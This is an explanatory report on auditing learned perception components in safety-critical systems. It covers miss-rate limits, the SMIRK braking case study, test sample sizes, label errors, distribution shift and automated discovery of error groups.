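# Auditing learned perception in safety-critical systems: finding errors, making them interpretable, and what happens when conditions change

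## What a learned perception component does and what an audit must show

A perception component is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about the world. In a car, it takes in camera images, radar echoes or lidar scans (distance measurements by laser) and outputs something like "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". In a hospital, it might take in a CT scan and output "nodule, left lung, 8 millimetres". A braking system or a clinician then acts on the statement. Engineers now commonly build such components by machine learning rather than by writing rules for recognising, say, a pedestrian. They collect a large set of images, have people mark the pedestrians, and run an algorithm that adjusts the millions of weights in a neural network until its outputs match the marks.

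A perception component must be checked if its errors can injure someone. An audit is a documented check, by people or by tools they can inspect, of whether the component's errors stay within stated limits under stated conditions. One limit might be a maximum miss rate, the share of relevant objects or findings that the component fails to report. The conditions make up the operating domain: the places, weather, speeds, patients or scanners for which the system is approved. To identify errors, an auditor also needs the ground truth, the actual state of the world, which usually comes from human labels or a better sensor.

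### From the camera to the brakes

Pedestrian emergency braking shows the whole chain on a small scale. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe a braking system that they built for a driving simulator and published together with its data and its safety argument. (They stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.)

The radar first detects an object ahead. Ordinary code then calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their current speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network, which draws boxes around possible pedestrians and gives each a confidence score. When the network finds a pedestrian, a second network compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar. A few hand-written rules check that the result is physically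 plausible. If the detection passes all these checks and the combined confidence exceeds a threshold, the car brakes at full force.

At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds. The network has to process at least ten images a second, so the car moves roughly two metres from one image to the next.

The braking logic depends on the box in the image and the object on the radar being the same thing, on the position being right, and on the result arriving while there is still room to stop. It also treats "no pedestrian" as meaning that no pedestrian is on the road. Because the radar triggers everything else, SMIRK will not brake for a person the radar misses, however clearly the camera shows them.

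SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. A US safety standard issued in May 2024 sets a harder test for new cars, which must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. The agency cited test results in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

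### Kinds of error, and whom they endanger

The most obvious error is a miss, where a pedestrian is present but the component does not report one. The pedestrian bears nearly all of the danger. Borg and colleagues rate the severity as very high but the controllability as high too, since the driver can still brake. The controllability rating depends on a driver who is watching the road, so it would not hold in a car without one.

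In a false alarm, the component reports a pedestrian where there is none. Engineers call the resulting braking ghost braking, and it endangers the people in the car and anyone following it. Borg and colleagues rate ghost braking as slightly less severe than a miss, though it can still kill, but much worse for controllability because the driver has no chance to counteract the brakes. It also happens outside simulators. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report from the American trucking press, describes a federal investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints of automatic braking when the road was clear. Sometimes the truck came to a complete stop in its lane.

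Lowering the network's confidence threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases false detections, and raising it does the opposite. Part of the dispute over the US standard is about this trade-off. The head of the carmakers' association argues that without substantial changes the rule would make equipped cars drive erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story in French.

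In a misclassification, the component detects an object but assigns it the wrong class. The severity depends on which classes it confuses. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that mistaking a person for road surface is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, though a standard training objective penalises both equally. In SMIRK, classifying a traffic cone as a pedestrian causes ghost braking, while classifying a pedestrian as a cone amounts to missing the pedestrian.

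SMIRK's requirements allow position errors of up to 50 centimetres, which can be the difference between someone waiting on the verge and someone standing in the lane. Such an error can likewise make the system brake for a person in no danger or fail to brake for a person in the road.

Late detection is easy to overlook, because a test that scores images one at a time may still count the pedestrian as found. A car at 70 km/h that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs about 24 metres to stop. If the detection comes half a second late, the car travels nearly 10 of those metres before braking and reaches the pedestrian at about 45 km/h instead of stopping just short. Delay often comes from flicker, in which a detection appears, vanishes and reappears over consecutive images. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at the car supplier Bosch, illustrated this in the University of York's *Zen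 and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018) with a network that might score an object as 83% pedestrian in one frame and, in a nearly identical next frame, as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign. Under SMIRK's requirements, in 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian within 80 metres may be missed in more than one image.

An auditor learns little from a single accuracy figure. Abrecht and colleagues also note that average scores usually count every object equally, although a pedestrian close to the car matters more than one far away.

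### The missing specification

An auditor of ordinary software starts from a written specification. For SMIRK's time-to-collision routine, a reviewer can read the code, compare it with the formula and try awkward inputs, such as an object that is moving away. The pedestrian network cannot be checked this way, because nobody can write down in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like. SMIRK's camera delivers 752 by 480 pixels, so even in greyscale the number of different images it could produce has more than 860,000 digits.

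The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes the set of training examples as the specification for a learned component. This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs, so safety depends on the component behaving smoothly between examples, which some algorithms do not do reliably. The specification can also contain mistakes, wherever an annotator left out a box or chose the wrong label, and accidental patterns. The report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that did well on its examples but relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

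A reviewer mostly cannot assess a network by reading its weights. Engineers choose each feature in hand-built vision software, but a network learns its features in training, and Abrecht and colleagues describe them as mostly counterintuitive to humans. Evaluation is then little more than statistical testing of a black box. They add that two networks with the same score can fail on completely different inputs. Formal proof is also limited. According to the National Academies, existing methods can certify that some classifiers withstand certain small changes to the pixels, but these guarantees cover a very restricted class of changes and the methods do not scale to large networks.

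Abrecht and colleagues call the missing specification a virtue because it makes learning usable on problems that nobody can specify in detail, so it is not purely a defect. An auditor who insists on a full written definition of "pedestrian" will end up with no detector. The National Academies' report recommends specifying how many examples the data must contain and along which dimensions they must vary, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. It also suggests that several teams draw up requirements independently, and it treats good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are sound.

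### Testing, inspecting, monitoring

People use "audit" for three activities with different purposes. Testing before release means running the component on labelled data not used in training and counting the errors. The error rate can go into a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but it doesn't explain why the errors happen. To find out, someone has to inspect individual errors, looking at the images with missed pedestrians and noticing, say, that most of the people are standing in front of a dark hedge. This is slow, and a reviewer who has studied forty failures still doesn't know how common the hedge problem is. Monitoring in use happens after release, when there are no labels to compare with, so a runtime monitor, such as the second network in SMIRK, can only look for signs that an output may be wrong.

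If an audit approves a system for clear daylight, the car needs a way to detect whether it is in clear daylight. The National Academies' report gives the example of a system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but detecting light and fog may well require computer vision, another learned component whose errors undermine the audit's guarantee. Fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera may also confuse a camera that is looking for fog. Designers have to tune this detector to catch essentially every departure from the approved conditions without constantly raising false alarms. Its measured error rate is informative only if the test data represent the ways in which conditions can depart from those approved, and the report concludes that nobody can check such an assumption before deployment.

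### Structural constraints

Inspecting errors one by one takes people a lot of time, so designers look for things that a person can check once. One example is a structural constraint, which is a restriction set by the designer that rules out some wrong outputs or gives an internal quantity a stated meaning. It can be inside the model or around it.

Some constraints make the model compute its answer from readable concepts. A pedestrian detector might have to output "head", "legs" and "upright" first and then use only those to reach its answer, so that someone reviewing a miss could see which concept was wrong. Other constraints come from geometry and physics. SMIRK, for example, has a simple rule that rejects any detection floating in the air. Such a rule also needs auditing, because a person standing where the road climbs ahead appears higher in the image, and a crude version of the rule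 would reject a real pedestrian.

Cross-checks compare outputs that must agree if they are all correct. In Burton's example, a pedestrian in the centre of one image should not disappear from another taken milliseconds later.

The last kind is an error bound. Suppose the reported distance is never more than 5% above the true distance. Then a car that brakes as soon as the reported distance falls to 1.05 times its stopping distance will always start braking in time, if we ignore the delay between images. Proving this takes one line of arithmetic and no knowledge of how the network works, so the difficult part is showing that the 5% bound holds.

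### Distribution shift

Every test result describes a component's performance on the data used in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or audit a component and the data it receives in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define its forms in terms of probabilities. Below, *x* is the input and *y* is the correct answer.

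In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but the right answer for any given input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. For example, a driving vision model trained on daytime images might be used at night, when pedestrians look different but the correct label is still "pedestrian". In radiology, a hospital might buy a new scanner that produces images with a different contrast, while the diseases stay the same.

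In a label shift, the frequency of each class, *p(y)*, changes, but the appearance of each class, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. Wheelchair users are rare in most driving data, so a detector that often misses them can still have a low overall miss rate. That rate would rise outside a rehabilitation clinic, where wheelchair users are more common. In radiology, a tool might find 90% of tumours and raise a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans. In a specialist clinic where 20 patients in 100 have a tumour, about 69% of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where 2 in 100 do, only about 16% are correct, even though the tool and its error rates are the same. The error rates may also get worse. The National Academies' report explains that statistical learning gains accuracy on common cases by sacrificing accuracy on rare ones, which causes trouble when a system trained at a university hospital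 moves to one with a very different mix of patients.

In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes, so *p(y|x)* is different. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which many datasets lack and which a detector would tend to class as pedestrians. If a carmaker at first accepts that label for the riders and later gives them their own class because they move faster, "pedestrian" becomes a mistake even though the images have not changed. Similarly, if a radiology society raises the size at which a lung nodule calls for a follow-up scan from 4 to 6 millimetres, an alarm for a 5-millimetre nodule that used to be correct becomes a false alarm. Rerunning the old test won't reveal this shift, because its labels contain the old answers and the component will still score well.

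Real changes tend to combine these forms. Hodge and colleagues describe a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected.

Two questions matter most to anyone who has to sign off on such a component. The first is how much human checking structure saves once the work of checking the structure itself is counted. The second is whether an audit result still holds when conditions change, for example whether a miss rate measured under an overhead sun still applies on the same road at dusk.

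## Setting an error limit and testing it on labelled data

An auditor can only judge a miss rate against a limit, and that limit has to be based on the harm that misses cause. This harm can vary between cars, so a 3% miss rate that is harmless in one may be deadly in another. For a car, the calculation starts with collisions and works back to a limit for the perception component.

### From collisions to a permitted miss rate

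Suppose a regulator accepts at most one collision caused by a missed pedestrian in every 10 million kilometres of driving. Suppose also that a dangerous encounter, in which the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes, happens once every 1,000 kilometres. (Both numbers are hypothetical.) The car then has 10,000 dangerous encounters in 10 million kilometres and may miss the pedestrian in one of them, so the permitted miss rate is 1 in 10,000 encounters. In general:

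permitted miss rate = tolerable collision rate ÷ (rate of dangerous encounters × share of misses that end in a collision)

The example assumes that every miss ends in a collision. If an attentive driver brakes in time after half of the misses, the limit relaxes to 1 in 5,000. In a city where dangerous encounters happen every 100 kilometres, the limit tightens to 1 in 100,000, so a detector that passes on country roads could fail there.

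The limit applies to encounters, but engineers usually test detectors on single images. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that published safety cases leave out the argument connecting the two. One template it examines includes sample claims that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template doesn't explain how many crashes the errors in the other 13% would cause.

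Their remedy is to multiply three probabilities for each hazard: how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the component then makes a sequence of errors long enough to matter, and how often that sequence ends in a crash. They give each hazard a share of the total risk budget and reserve some for hazards nobody has listed.

Salay and colleagues work this through for a lidar detector in a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h in a small German city. The detector processes ten frames a second, and a tracker keeps each detected object until the detector has missed it in nine frames in a row. Using physics and simulation, they find that the shortest dangerous lapse in braking lasts about half a second, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

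In test recordings, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, the calculation uses the upper ends of 99% confidence intervals for these rates, 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses in different frames are independent, the binomial formula gives 14 or more misses in about 1 in 87,000 approaches in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighting these results by how common each type of scene is gives about 1 in 10,000 overall.

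They pessimistically assume that every such lapse ends in a crash and that there is a stopped car at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. The resulting bound is 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames. This is not reassuring, because it allows a crash every 5,000 kilometres.

Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of this bound, although they are rare and the detector did slightly better in them. This is because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Even the 11.0% is too low, because the bell-curve approximation is inaccurate with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation gives about 15%, which raises the estimated chance of a dangerous sequence in a crowded scene from 0.2% to about 3%.

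The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector always misses one car in 1,000, the risk per approach is at least 1 in 1,000, which is ten times their result, however well it detects the other cars.

### AMLAS, a method for building the argument

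An error figure also needs evidence that the data, training and tests were suitable. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-stage method for collecting this evidence, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), and illustrates it with a road sign detector.

Developers first identify the component's role in the vehicle and the hazards it can contribute to. If it misses a stop sign, the car can enter a junction at speed. Reading a sign correctly can also be dangerous if the sign doesn't apply to the car, as when a car on a motorway stops for a sign meant only for the exit. In the second stage, developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component. The next three stages cover the data, the training and a test on inputs not used in training. Finally, developers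 put the component into the vehicle and check that it still meets the original safety requirements. If any stage fails, developers may have to return to an earlier one.

Each stage has a template for its part of the safety case. The templates use a standard diagram notation in which a claim is divided into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence, such as a test report. The diagrams also show the assumptions behind each claim, so a reviewer can see what would undermine it.

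AMLAS makes it harder to forget a step, but it doesn't set the error limit. Developers can follow every stage and still choose a miss rate that nobody has connected to a tolerable number of collisions.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a simulated braking system, and wrote all 34 documents the method calls for.

They generated all their data in a simulator. Eight human figures each crossed the road or walked along it in 616 scripted scenarios, with different speeds, angles and distances. They used three adult figures in the training data and held back a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final test. In that test, engineers who had not developed the detector ran it on 208,884 images.

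Borg and colleagues took most of their limits from earlier papers on pedestrian detection, partly to make results comparable, and checked that SMIRK could meet them. They did not derive the limits from a tolerable collision rate. The table gives the main results, first for the detector alone and then with the second network that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
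|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

On its own, the detector exceeds the limit on false detections, mainly because it mistakes some pyramids for people. The second network rejects every pyramid but also thousands of correct detections, which makes misses at close range about 18 times as common.

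Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but for five-image sequences their test report uses a limit of 3% instead of the 1% in the written requirement. The complete system, at 2.3%, meets only the 3% limit.

The other doubt is that the system appears to miss the construction worker more often than the 7% limit allows. The second network rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of him. Each of the three figures went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in roughly 29,000 of the close-range images. His miss rate is therefore about 9%, while the average over all three figures is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues examined children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found them well within the limits. The construction worker is an example of an error group, a set of inputs on which the model errs more often than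 it does on average.

They also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the person started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and the brakes hardly slowed the car before the impact. Perfect detection could not have prevented that collision, because the system can only brake and had too little time to do so.

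Borg and colleagues report considerable limits to their work. The simulated world contains only what someone put there, so the detector never had to tell a person from a postbox or a bush. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The second network is so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

SMIRK's requirements allow its detector to miss up to 7% of images, but this limit alone does not determine how likely the detector is to miss a pedestrian in five images in a row. At a miss rate of exactly 7%, the chance is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000, if the misses are independent. If the detector instead misses some pedestrians in every image and the rest in none, the chance is 7%, or about 1 in 14. SMIRK's requirement for five-image sequences narrows this range.

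### Claims that a formal proof brings to light

A safety case can have a logical gap that its reviewers miss. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) tests a small safety case by translating it into formulas and trying to prove its conclusion with theorem-proving software.

Engineers usually score the box a detector draws around a pedestrian by its overlap with the labelled box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. SMIRK counts a detection as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5. Cheng and colleagues show that this score can conflict with safety. A box that cuts off the pedestrian's arm may score above 0.5, but a car that treats everything outside the box as free road could hit the arm. A much larger box around the whole pedestrian may score below 0.5, even though a car that stays outside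 it can't hit the person.

They therefore call a detection safe only if the box encloses the whole labelled box. To achieve this, they measure how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow and enlarge all later boxes by the largest factors found, which in their illustration are 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height. The first version of the safety case rested on two claims:

- The training data faithfully represent the operating domain.
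- On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.

From these claims, the argument concluded that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues gave the first claim an extremely strong meaning, that whatever holds for the detector on the training data also holds in the operating domain. The proof still failed, because the argument did not state that the labelled box covers the actual pedestrian, or that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The proof succeeded once both were added.

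The second addition is trivial, but the first is a claim about the people who drew the boxes, and it may be false. Some safety cases combine confidence scores for individual claims into an overall score. If both original claims were certain, this method would have given the conclusion full confidence, even though the conclusion didn't follow from them. The proof doesn't establish that the first addition is true, but it shows the reviewer what still needs evidence. Here, that means checking labels and testing on new data.

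### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the component misses a proportion *p* of encounters and the encounters are independent. The chance of *n* encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a test produces no misses, the auditor can rule out any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. At the borderline:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

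*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles *n* independent encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system meets a limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At one dangerous encounter per 1,000 kilometres, this means 30 million kilometres of driving, or three years for a fleet of 100 cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year.

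Each miss increases the number of encounters the test needs. With one miss, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor needs 47,000 encounters, and with two misses, 63,000. The auditor has to choose the number of encounters before the test begins, because extending a failed test until it passes invalidates the 95% confidence level.

A test of the minimum size will also reject many components that meet the limit. One that misses 1 in 20,000 encounters is twice as good as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. To pass three times out of four, a component would have to be about ten times as good as the limit requires.

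By this measure, SMIRK's 25 scenarios show very little. Even if they had been a random sample of real encounters, 25 detections out of 25 would only show that the miss rate is below about 11%. Borg and colleagues instead chose them to cover combinations of speed, distance and direction.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, argue that testers should look for inputs likely to expose defects. They added such inputs to the test data for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector, which lowered measured performance in both cases, as intended. Choosing hard cases on purpose is a good way to find faults, but the resulting miss rate no longer estimates the miss rate in operation. An auditor who wants to use the rule of three still needs a random sample from the operating domain.

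### Why video frames count for less

A five-second encounter filmed at ten frames a second yields 50 images, so 600 encounters yield 30,000. However, 30,000 is the wrong sample size for the formula because the images are not independent. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, and if the detector misses the person in one frame, it will often miss them in the next.

Suppose each encounter has *m* frames, and any two frames from the same encounter have a correlation of *r* between their errors. If the frames were independent, the variance of the average error in an encounter would be *s*²/*m*, where *s*² is the variance for a single frame. With correlation, each of the *m* frames also shares some of its variation with the *m* − 1 others, and the variance becomes:

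(*s*²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The factor on the right is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would provide the same information. For the 30,000 frames from 600 encounters:

| Correlation *r* | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | about 5,100 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | about 1,200 |
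| 1 | 50 | 600 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a test that seemed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 frames supports only about 1 in 400.

SMIRK's published figures show signs of this correlation. Within 80 metres, the complete system misses about 2% of pedestrian images. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure is 2.3%, about six times as high. One cause may be the system's rule that an object rejected once by the second network stays rejected in all later images.

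The roughly 203,000 pedestrian images in the final test come from 1,848 scenarios, about 110 images each. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.5, they provide as much information as about 3,700 independent images. For errors that depend on a person's appearance, the effective number is even lower, because the images show only three different pedestrian figures.

An auditor can estimate *r* from a test with many misses, but not from a test with none. In that case, the cautious choice is to assume *r* = 1 and count encounters. Even encounters may not be independent if they happen on the same street or in the same fog.

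### What people do, and what their mistakes cost

These calculations depend on the labels being correct. In a careful test, two annotators label each encounter independently and a third person settles any disagreement (adjudication). If each annotator needs a minute per encounter, labelling 30,000 encounters takes a combined 1,000 hours before adjudication.

Label mistakes can distort the miss rate in both directions. If an annotator marks a bush as a pedestrian, a correct detector appears to have missed someone. If the annotator overlooks a pedestrian whom the detector also overlooked, a real miss disappears from the count. The second mistake is more dangerous and harder to find. Reviewing every disagreement between detector and label will expose the bush but never the pedestrian whom both overlooked. (Automatic comparisons between sensors or successive frames can find some of these.)

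Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include label errors in the calculation. They assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a real failure:

true miss rate ≤ miss rate measured against the labels + share of wrong labels

Their example is a stop-sign recogniser for German roads. It may miss at most 0.2% of signs, and they want 99.99% confidence in the result. With 100,000 test images and perfect labels, the recogniser passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, it has to miss fewer than 64. If 0.2% are wrong, the label error rate equals the limit, so no recogniser can pass, however many images the testers add.

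The worst case may be too harsh, since some wrong labels will be on signs that the recogniser read correctly. But Kläs and colleagues point out that images that are hard to label also tend to be hard for the recogniser, so the two kinds of error probably coincide more often than they would by chance. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires that fewer than one label in 10,000 be wrong. Two annotators who each miss 1% of pedestrians would together miss as few as 1 in 10,000 only if their mistakes were independent, and both will probably miss the same figure in a dark doorway.

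Possible failures outside the approved conditions count towards the same 0.2%. If 0.05% of uses fall outside Germany or involve redesigned signs, and the recogniser might fail on all of these, Kläs and colleagues leave only about 0.15% for failures within its scope. In their example, a runtime check that catches 85 of 200 failures raises the limit to 0.21%, and label errors then lower it to 0.11%.

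Simulated data need no human labelling, because the simulator records where everyone is. But Borg and colleagues describe a case where something below a pedestrian's arm, probably a single pixel, made the ground-truth box much larger, so a reasonable detection counted as a false positive.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Another model can do much of the labelling. It might be a large network that is too slow to use in a car but can process each whole recording, including later frames in which a pedestrian is closer and easier to see. This model will also make mistakes, so an auditor who treats its labels as correct will get a biased estimate of the miss rate.

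Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to correct this bias. People label a small random sample, the machine labels that sample and a much larger one, and the difference between the two on the small sample serves as a correction. Let *Y* be 1 if the human label shows that the detector missed the pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. Let *f* be the machine's verdict on the same question. With *n* human-labelled encounters and *N* others, the estimate, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) writes it out, is:

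estimated miss rate = average of *f* over the *N* encounters + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* encounters

Suppose the machine flags a miss in 0.8% of 100,000 encounters. People check another 2,000 encounters and find 20 misses. The machine flags 13 of these, plus two that were not real, for a total of 15. This is five too few, so the correction is 5/2,000, or 0.25%. Adding it to 0.8% gives an estimated miss rate of 1.05%.

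The uncertainty comes from both averages, and its variance is:

variance of *f* ÷ *N* + variance of (*Y* − *f*) ÷ *n*

The first term is tiny because *N* is large. The second is small if people and the machine rarely disagree. In the example, the 95% interval extends about 0.3 percentage points either side of the estimate. With the 2,000 human labels alone, it would extend 0.44 points, and matching the combined method would take more than 4,000 human labels. The machine saves about half of the human work here, and a more accurate one would save more.

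Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the intervals are valid without any assumption about how the machine works. A poor machine still widens the interval, and can even make it wider than the interval from human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) solves this by weighting the machine's labels according to their quality, so that bad ones count for little.

Choosing which encounters people label can also reduce the number of labels needed. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes a method that sends people mainly the cases the machine is uncertain about and adjusts the calculation for this uneven selection. In the paper's experiments, the largest saving was over 80% of the labels that conventional statistics would require. The saving depends on the machine being uncertain when it is wrong. If it confidently overlooks people in wheelchairs, for instance, the method will send few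 of those cases to a human.

These methods still need accurate human labels, because any error in *Y* carries over into the correction. They also assume that both samples come from the same distribution. If people check recordings from summer and the machine labels those from winter, the correction may be wrong.

The method is more useful for error rates of around a percent or more than for proving that misses are very rare. *PERRY* (2025) notes that the interval relies on the estimate being asymptotically normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve once the sample is large enough. If the machine misses 1 in 10,000 encounters, a human-checked sample of 2,000 will probably contain no misses. If people and machine agree on the whole sample, the correction and its estimated variance are both zero, and the interval looks extremely narrow. But by the rule of three, the machine could still be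 wrong in 3 of every 2,000 encounters, or 0.15%, which is 15 times the limit of 1 in 10,000.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the main road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by inadequate performance without a fault, as when a working detector misses a pedestrian. According to Sahu and Carlan, it requires data sets that approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. Neither document sets a permitted miss rate for pedestrians, so manufacturers have to derive and defend their own.

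In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation. Two industry bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint effort to write a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

In its 2022 revised guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to explain how clinicians established the ground truth and resolved disagreements. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA also asks for results by patient subgroup. FDA guidance is not binding.

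## Finding groups of errors and explaining them after training

A component can meet its overall error limit and still endanger one kind of person, as SMIRK appears to do with the construction worker. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, or 1%. If 200 of those pedestrians are pushing bicycles and the detector misses 60 of them, its miss rate is 30% for that group and 0.4% for everyone else.

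The overall miss rate can fall while the group's miss rate rises. If an update cuts misses among everyone else from 40 to 20 but raises misses among people pushing bicycles from 60 to 70, the overall rate falls to 0.9%. A team that checks only the overall rate will release the update, although the detector now misses more than a third of the people pushing bicycles.

An auditor could find this problem in minutes if the test images had labels for bicycles. Borg and colleagues could count errors for each pedestrian figure because their simulator recorded who was in every scenario. Real test images usually come with bounding boxes and class labels but no record of what each person was carrying, wearing or standing in front of, and nobody can label every property that might matter. The auditor has to work out which property the errors share, a task researchers call slice discovery.

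*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three common reasons why a model makes many errors on a particular group of inputs. The group may be rare in the training data, like photographs taken at night. Its training labels may be wrong more often than those of other groups. Or the model may rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but is missing in this group. For example, some networks trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube inserted to treat the condition. They often miss a collapsed lung in patients without a drain, including those who haven't been treated yet.

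### Searching for groups automatically

Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino, an early attempt to automate the search for groups of errors. It needs labelled test images and the model's outputs for them, but no access to the model's internals.

Domino first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For ordinary photographs, it uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP also embeds text and gives an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings. Two photographs of people pushing bicycles therefore get similar embeddings even if few of their pixels match.

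Next, Domino sorts the images into groups by content and by error. For an image with embedding *z*, correct label *y* and model output *ŷ*, it calculates:

fit = sum over all groups *j* of P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)ᵞ × P(*ŷ* | *j*)ᵞ

P(*j*) is the share of images in group *j*. P(*z* | *j*) is high if the image resembles the others in the group, and the last two terms are high if the group's images tend to have this label and this output. An algorithm alternates between assigning images to groups and re-estimating the groups, until the combined fit over all images stops improving. The exponent γ sets how much the label and output count relative to the image's content. At γ = 0, the groups reflect content alone, so a detector's hits and misses are mixed together. If γ is very large, Domino groups all the misses together whatever the images show, so people can't tell what they have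 in common.

Domino then describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. If that class is "pedestrian", the subtraction removes what all pedestrians share, so that "bicycle" can stand out. Domino then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder, from a list of thousands.

A person still has to look at the images and decide whether the description fits, then check the error rate on new images, because a search through many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a component errs on 2.5% of images regardless of what they show, and a search examines 1,000 groups of 20 images each. About 13 of the groups will contain three or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 15%.

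Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases where they already knew which group the model failed on, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases, they trained a model on data that would make it fail on a chosen group, and in others they simulated a model with such a weakness. Domino identified 36% of these groups, while earlier methods identified at most 23%. On photographs, it ranked the correct name for the group first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the errors, and among the top ten in 49% to 57%.

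The results also depended heavily on the embedding. When the failing model's own internal representations replaced CLIP's, the search on photographs was much less precise, except where the model relied on a misleading cue. A model that relies on chest drains must represent them somehow, whereas a model trained on very few night scenes may not represent night distinctly. On the photographs with misleading cues, Domino's grouping method also performed worse than a far simpler one that sorted images by correct label and model output.

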